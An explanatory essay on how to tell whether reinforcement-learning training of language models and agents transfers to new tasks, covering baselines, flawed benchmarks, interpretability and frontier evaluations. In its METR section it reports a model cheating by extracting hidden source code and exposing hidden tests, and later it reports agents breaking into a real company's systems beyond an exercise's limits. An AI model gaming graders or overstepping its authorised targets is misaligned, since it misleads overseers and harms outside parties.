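The Kitchen result is ambiguous because Kitchen has its own commands, objects and rules, and any of them could have caused the failure. Testing the agent on a version of Kitchen with Storeroom's commands would help isolate the effect of the commands. If the agent scored 45% there, and the untrained model still scored 20%, much of the original failure would have come from the unfamiliar commands. The type of renaming also matters. An agent that succeeds when "take" becomes "grab" but fails when it becomes "zup" relies on the ordinary meanings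 of words, which is a much milder limitation than needing the exact strings from training.

Random tests can miss the rare situations in which an agent fails. A search for the worst case can find them, as the attacks on Go programs did, but it does not show how often they arise in normal use. A search that finds nothing may have been too short or looked in the wrong places. Witty and colleagues did not choose their edits to defeat the agent, so its failures are better evidence of narrowness than failures that only a determined attacker can produce.

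### Several environments, new problems and further practice

With several environments, a developer can train one agent in each and test every agent in all of them. Xi and colleagues did this with five. These invented success rates, in percent, show why the whole table matters:

| Trained in | Storeroom | Kitchen | Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Storeroom | 85 | 21 | 44 |
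| Kitchen | 23 | 80 | 45 |
| Office | 21 | 19 | 78 |

The Storeroom agent gains 14 points in Office, but training in Kitchen brings almost the same gain. The improvement therefore probably comes from something both games teach, perhaps only to write one command per line, rather than from a skill specific to Storeroom. Carrying that habit into Office would still be transfer, but of a much smaller skill.

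A model can't recall answers to problems written after its training, but it may have practiced on the same type of problem. In *Does "generalization" generalize?*, the blogger shash42 argues that developers now need only a description of a test to produce training data aimed at it, so preparation can raise scores even on a benchmark that regularly adds new questions. New problems may also be easier or harder than the old ones. Running older models on both sets gives some idea of how much the difficulty changed.

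For this reason, shash42 wants evaluations to measure how efficiently a model learns from new experience. In Storeroom, the developer could count how many practice episodes the trained agent and the base model each need to reach 80% under the new key rule. If the trained agent needs 1,000 and the base model 5,000, the earlier training saved four-fifths of the practice, even though the agent's immediate score was only 22%. If both need 5,000, the earlier training saved no practice, and if the trained agent needs 8,000, its old habits are slowing its learning.

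An agent that copes well with a change immediately may not be quick to adapt through further training. Witty and colleagues gave Amidar's enemies a new way of moving, froze the image-processing layers of each agent's network and retrained the rest for 25 million steps. The agents that had coped best with the edits to the game did not consistently do best after this retraining.

### What to compare the trained model with

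The Storeroom agent's starting score of 20% may be too low. If the untrained model wrote "I'll pick up the key" where the game accepts only "take key", a better prompt might raise its score to 50%, and training would then account for only 35 points of improvement. Weak baselines like this are common. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven papers on reinforcement learning and found that most of the papers reported lower scores for the base model than the official ones.

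In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured how much answer format can affect test scores. He tested four pairs of openly released 7-billion-parameter models, each pair consisting of a base model and a version trained by reinforcement learning, mainly on mathematics. He gave them three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics and scored the answers with programs copied from public code, most of which look first for a letter in a typeset box. The base models usually wrote something like "The correct answer is B" in plain text, while the trained models more often put the B in a box.

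The average gain was 22.5 points when scored with these programs. When Lyu rescored the same answers with a program that accepts either form, the gain was 4.0 points, so 82% of the original gain was a change of format. The share was 77% when language models read the answers independently, and still 79% when the prompt explicitly asked for a box. For one pair on one test, different programs scored the same answers as a gain of 30.6 points, a gain of 1.0 point and a loss of 1.8 points.

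Lyu used his own prompts and pairing of programs with tests, so the 82% does not correct any published result. It also may not hold for larger models. In a pair of 32-billion-parameter models, the format share was 2.1%, plus or minus about 20 percentage points. The base model in that pair already boxed nearly every answer when asked.

Another control is a training run with uninformative rewards. Coin-toss rewards have raised some models' mathematics scores. If they also raised the Storeroom agent's score to 35%, the real reward would account for only 50 points of its 65-point gain.

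Both models also need the same number of attempts, since extra attempts alone raise Pass@N. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) compares a small Qwen model before and after GRPO, with 256 attempts per problem. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the trained model solved 5.4% of problems that the base model never solved, but failed on 6.3% that the base model did solve. Some of this disagreement is chance, since two sets of attempts by the same model would also disagree. A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average will miss it in 37% of sets that size. Drawing a second set from the base model would show how much disagreement chance alone produces.

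For agents, an equal budget includes the number of times they can interact with the environment. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) therefore extends Pass@N to count rounds of interaction as well as attempts. On one type of question, a trained agent given 64 attempts at each problem solved 24% of the problems at least once without any interaction and 85% with one round, and further rounds did not increase that percentage.

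Repeating the training run can change how a score should be interpreted. Suppose the developer trains five Storeroom agents from different random seeds, and with renamed commands they score 22%, 25%, 28%, 60% and 65%. The average is 40%, but no agent scores within 10 points of it. Two agents have mostly learned to use the command list and three have not. Testing only one agent would not reveal this split, even over thousands of episodes.

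Results can also depend on the model family and its earlier training. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang et al., 2025) found that many surprising results appear only when the model is already strong on the task, while ordinary reinforcement learning also works on harder tasks. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning raised Pass@1 but lowered Pass@32, while reinforcement learning applied directly to the pre-trained model widened the range of problems it could solve.

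### When the test is at fault

Even a careful comparison fails if the test marks correct work as wrong. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. The model receives a bug report and the code, writes a fix without seeing the tests, and passes only if every test succeeds. Three engineers reviewed each task before the benchmark's release in 2024.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%, or about 82 tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details missing from the bug report. For example, one set of tests imported a function named "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the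 tests checked for extra features. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three.

If no model could pass those 82 tasks honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. The best reported score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so a model close to the 83.6% limit could have improved a great deal without scoring much higher.

Memorisation also makes the scores harder to interpret. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. One task's tests required a parameter that its description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included the detail that the parameter had appeared in a later version of the software. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-month rise in the best score. OpenAI also had another model probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for memorised material,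 and all three reproduced details of some tasks or their solutions.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too and withdrew the recommendation. The best models' scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents and a researcher, who made the final judgement, classed 200 tasks as broken, while engineers found 249 in a separate review. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A reader who had audited the whole set judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, in a reply to *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

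If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 70%. A score of 80.3% therefore includes at least 10 points from broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. Models may also have passed broken tasks by guessing or remembering the hidden requirements. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

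These faults also affect evidence of transfer. The model that Surge AI trained on office tasks gained 5.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro. It would fail impossible tasks both before and after training, so including them would make a real gain look smaller. Weak tests and available solutions could exaggerate the gain if training made the model better at finding whatever the tests accept. Rescoring the model from before and after training on only the sound tasks would help show which effect is larger.

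### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine what training changed inside a network. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models on the same 47,000 mathematics problems, one copy of each by GRPO and another by SFT on a larger model's worked solutions. The GRPO copies scored higher than the SFT copies on all eight benchmarks, five of them outside mathematics.

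To compare the models, the researchers used a sparse crosscoder, which describes the activity of several networks as combinations of features from one shared list. Each feature has a separate direction in each network, and the size of that direction reflects how much the feature contributes there. For a base model and a trained one, the researchers calculated

size in trained model / (size in base model + size in trained model)

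A value of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally, and a value near 1 means it is almost unique to the trained model. SFT produced many features above 0.8, most of which appeared early in training. Reinforcement learning produced few, and the most distinctive ones kept changing until late in the run. A Llama model showed the same contrast.

The measurement may exaggerate such differences. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined crosscoders trained with an L1 penalty, which discourages large directions. The penalty can shrink a feature's direction in the base model to zero even when the base model has the feature. This or a related fault affected most of the features that seemed unique to their trained model. Shi and colleagues' crosscoder uses the same kind of penalty, so its counts of new features are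 doubtful. The contrast between the two training methods may survive, because the fault could affect both.

Shi and colleagues then looked for features responsible for transfer. On each of the five tests outside mathematics, they took the questions that the base model got wrong and the GRPO model got right, and kept the features that were much stronger in the GRPO model. Fifty features met this standard on all five tests in the smaller model, and 16 did in the larger one. Switching these features off made the GRPO models fail on 14% to 46% of the questions, and amplifying them in the base models corrected 12.5% to 56%. The features also had an effect on two tests that the researchers had not used to find them.

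This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the features and saw the answers change. But they measured the effects only on questions where the GRPO model started at 100% and the base model at zero, so any disturbance could only lower the first score and raise the second. A base model pushed into answering randomly would get about a quarter of four-option questions right, which could account for several of the smaller gains, though not for the 56%. The paper reports no comparison with changing an equal number of randomly chosen features, which would show how much any such change lowers or raises the scores.

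The larger model's overall score on one of the five tests, CommonsenseQA, also fell after GRPO, from 77.6% to 76.1%. It must have lost more correct answers than it gained, so features found using only the gains cannot explain its overall performance. The features may also concern how a model answers rather than what it knows. Lyu cites a 2026 study by Du and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning mainly strengthened features related to formatting.

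Finding knowledge inside a network is weaker evidence that the network uses it than changing that knowledge and seeing its behavior change. Suppose a decoder can tell from the Storeroom agent's internal activity which key opens which door, with 95% accuracy even under the new rule. The agent still succeeds on only 22% of those levels, so it has the information but fails to act on it. Methods for recovering a world model from an agent's choices have a similar limitation, because the recovered model may not be the one that guides the agent on other tasks.

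The developer could instead edit the activity so that it represents a blue door as the match for a red key. If the agent then carries the red key to the blue door, it uses that information to choose a door. It might still ignore the same information in Kitchen, so the developer would have to repeat the experiment there.

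## What is known of frontier models outside their tests

The developer of the Storeroom agent knows every level it trained on. For the strongest commercial models, often called frontier models, people outside the companies can see the test scores but not the tasks the models trained on. They also see these models do much worse at some kinds of real work than on the tests, and they disagree about why.

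### Three views of transfer

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people" (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). He described a coding model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second. He suspected that the teams who build training environments take ideas, perhaps unintentionally, from the tests they want models to do well on. If skills also transfer poorly, models' test scores will rise faster than their usefulness.

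Sutskever compared the models to a student who does very well at competitive programming after practising for 10,000 hours. Another student also does very well, after only 100 hours. Sutskever and his interviewer both expected the second student to have the better career. The comparison is a good reason to distrust a high score that follows heavy practice, but it does not show that the practice did any harm. The second student was more talented to begin with, and would probably still be talented after practising for 10,000 hours.

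He also argued that people's skill at seeing and walking may come from evolution, but that mathematics and programming are too recent to have shaped how we evolved, so people probably learn better than models do. That argument is partly about how much experience a learner needs, which Patel treats as a separate question. A model might need a million problems to learn a method and still be able to apply it widely.

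A more optimistic view is that training in enough environments will make models better at almost everything, as Sutskever says training on more text did. Patel raised the possibility of adding environments that reward building good applications as well as solving contest problems. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) describes a related argument, that companies had been using poor environments and that good ones would bring a sudden jump. The post rejects this because better environments had probably already driven much of the progress of 2024 and 2025, so further improvements should continue the trend without steepening it. The comparison with text is also imperfect, because people had already written about nearly every subject, whereas someone has to build each environment and its grader.

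Others in the industry recommend training on each valuable task directly, which needs little transfer. In Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, Will Brown and Johannes Hagemann of Prime Intellect, a company that sells tools for this, give the example of Cursor, which trained a coding model inside its own code editor. Brown asks whether a company would rather employ the smartest person in history or someone who has worked there for 30 years. He also says the same environment can serve as a test or as training material, which makes the practice Sutskever suspects very easy.

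Building training environments for each kind of task may be affordable. Redwood Research calculates that $1 billion would buy a million environments at $1,000 each. If paid computer work consisted of 10,000 kinds of task, that would be 100 environments for each. Agents trained on some Procgen games needed 10,000 levels, but language models start with far more skill. Grading may be the greater obstacle, since many jobs have no simple measure of success.

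### Unfamiliar games and two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The score compares a model's number of actions with a human baseline and is not simply the share of games solved. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the two models scored 0.43% and 0.18%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later did far better, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports. ARC Prize ran it with two harnesses and at several settings for how much it reasons before acting:

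| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that these two features raised an earlier model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. That model was GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

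OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so under the Standard harness both the game and the way of remembering are new to them. Astra's score of 62.7% measures how well it copes with both. Its score of 99.9% comes closer to measuring how well it learns a new game when its memory works as it did in training, and is the better guide for someone who uses the model through OpenAI's own products. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies because it gives every model the same interface.

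Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, which is a very large improvement. Many people instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. This is good evidence that a model can work out a new environment without more experience than a person needs. It is weaker evidence about transfer from training, because although the test games are private, a developer could train on the 25 public games and on generated games like them. ARC Prize notes that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike much real work, and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

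### One set of attempts, three results

The evaluation organisation METR (2026) estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it used intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests. Sol's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the attempts in which it cheated.

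| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure suits a user who wants the task done properly, but it may understate Sol's ability, because the model might have been able to do the work honestly. Leaving out attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several informative long tasks. Counting them as successes measures the ability to satisfy the grader, which is useful in real work only where the same loopholes exist. The Decoder also reports that only five of the test's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more.

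In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Models did much worse on the open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, says that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

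### Research without an automatic grader

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas of language models and one about detecting when a model's data has changed. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have memorised the findings. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for model use and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results as if for a leading conference.

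Both agents handled all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of 11 collaborators on the project had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, and criticised poorly justified data, conclusions that did not follow from the evidence and unclear writing.

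The agents' first hypotheses resembled the human authors', but the agents dropped them after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model-use budget unspent. When reviews criticised the research design, the agents mostly added caveats to their claims and continued with the same approach. A second test on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's harness, produced nearly all of the same failures.

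One would expect this if training had covered the parts of research that a program can check and the skill had not spread to the rest. But choosing a good research question may be harder than running experiments. The study had no human comparison group, and the original authors had spent months on questions that the agents had six days to answer. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had published or planned their own answers to the same questions. The scores were so low that bias probably did not change the verdicts, but two papers are too few to show how often agents would fail.

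In the same study, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance over some 15 rounds of revision, and its final reviews raised many of the same objections as the human experts did. But it listed the most damaging objections among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. One outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that opinion too much weight.

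Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable automatic judge of research could supply the reward for training models to do better research. Their results do not show that such a judge exists. Both papers deserved rejection, so a program that rejected everything would have agreed with the experts. They would also have to give the AI reviewer good papers to find out whether it can recognise quality. METR's November results are discouraging on this point, since Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

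### Work on real systems

Companies can also count how often their models succeed at the tasks employees give them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, uses such figures from OpenAI and Google to estimate that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmark scores are roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

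Much of that gap may come from whose working time is measured. METR times skilled programmers who may be new to the problem, and Naam acknowledges that a specialist can be up to ten times as fast. Correcting for a tenfold difference would leave a gap of three or four times. Naam also had to adjust OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and employees may hand over harder work as models improve. Even so, the figures agree with Redwood Research's 2025 prediction that ability on easily checked tasks would exceed real-world usefulness, which would still be high.

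Some skills do work outside tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Skill at attacking computers can transfer with little change because a computer used for training can run the same software as one in use, whereas a simulated robot hand differs from a real one. The agents' technical skill carried over better than their respect for the limits of the exercise.

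OpenAI later built a test based on the incident to check whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, and OpenAI reports 0% for Astra. Because the company designed the test around a failure it already knew about, the result is weak evidence of how Astra behaves in situations unlike that one.

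The commentator Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. If the report holds up, Claude cannot have done this by recalling an existing solution. But mathematics is among the subjects models train on most, so even this would not show that the skill transfers to subjects where answers can't be checked automatically. The same newsletter describes AI models as still remarkably bad at writing.

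### Transfer or coverage

A high score on a new task can come from transfer or from coverage, meaning that the developer trained the model on tasks of much the same kind. Suppose an outsider tests two models on 100 kinds of task:

| | Kinds practised | Success on those | Success on the others | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 90% | 60% | 72% |
| Model B | 80 | 85% | 20% | 72% |

An outsider sees the same average score for models A and B. But model A would succeed three times as often as model B on a kind of task that neither developer thought of, if that task resembled the others model B had not practised. Model B's results would vary more from task to task, but so would those of a model that had practised nothing and found some tasks harder than others. An outsider would need the list of practised tasks to tell which explanation is right, and developers keep that list secret.

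Access for outside evaluators has so far helped the public only a little. From August to October 2026, METR examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw data on training and on unreleased models, and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at nearly twice the earlier rate. METR warned that the index behind this estimate measures easily checked tasks and may overstate the real improvement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

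Experiments on small open models avoid the secrecy around frontier models, but they may not predict what happens in models with far more training. A frontier developer could settle more of the question by leaving a category of work, such as accounting, out of its reinforcement learning and measuring accounting skill before and after that training with the same harness. An outside evaluator could confirm, without publishing the training tasks, that they contained no accounting. Leaving a valuable category out of a commercial model's training would make the model less useful to customers, so the developer would probably have to pay for a separate training run.
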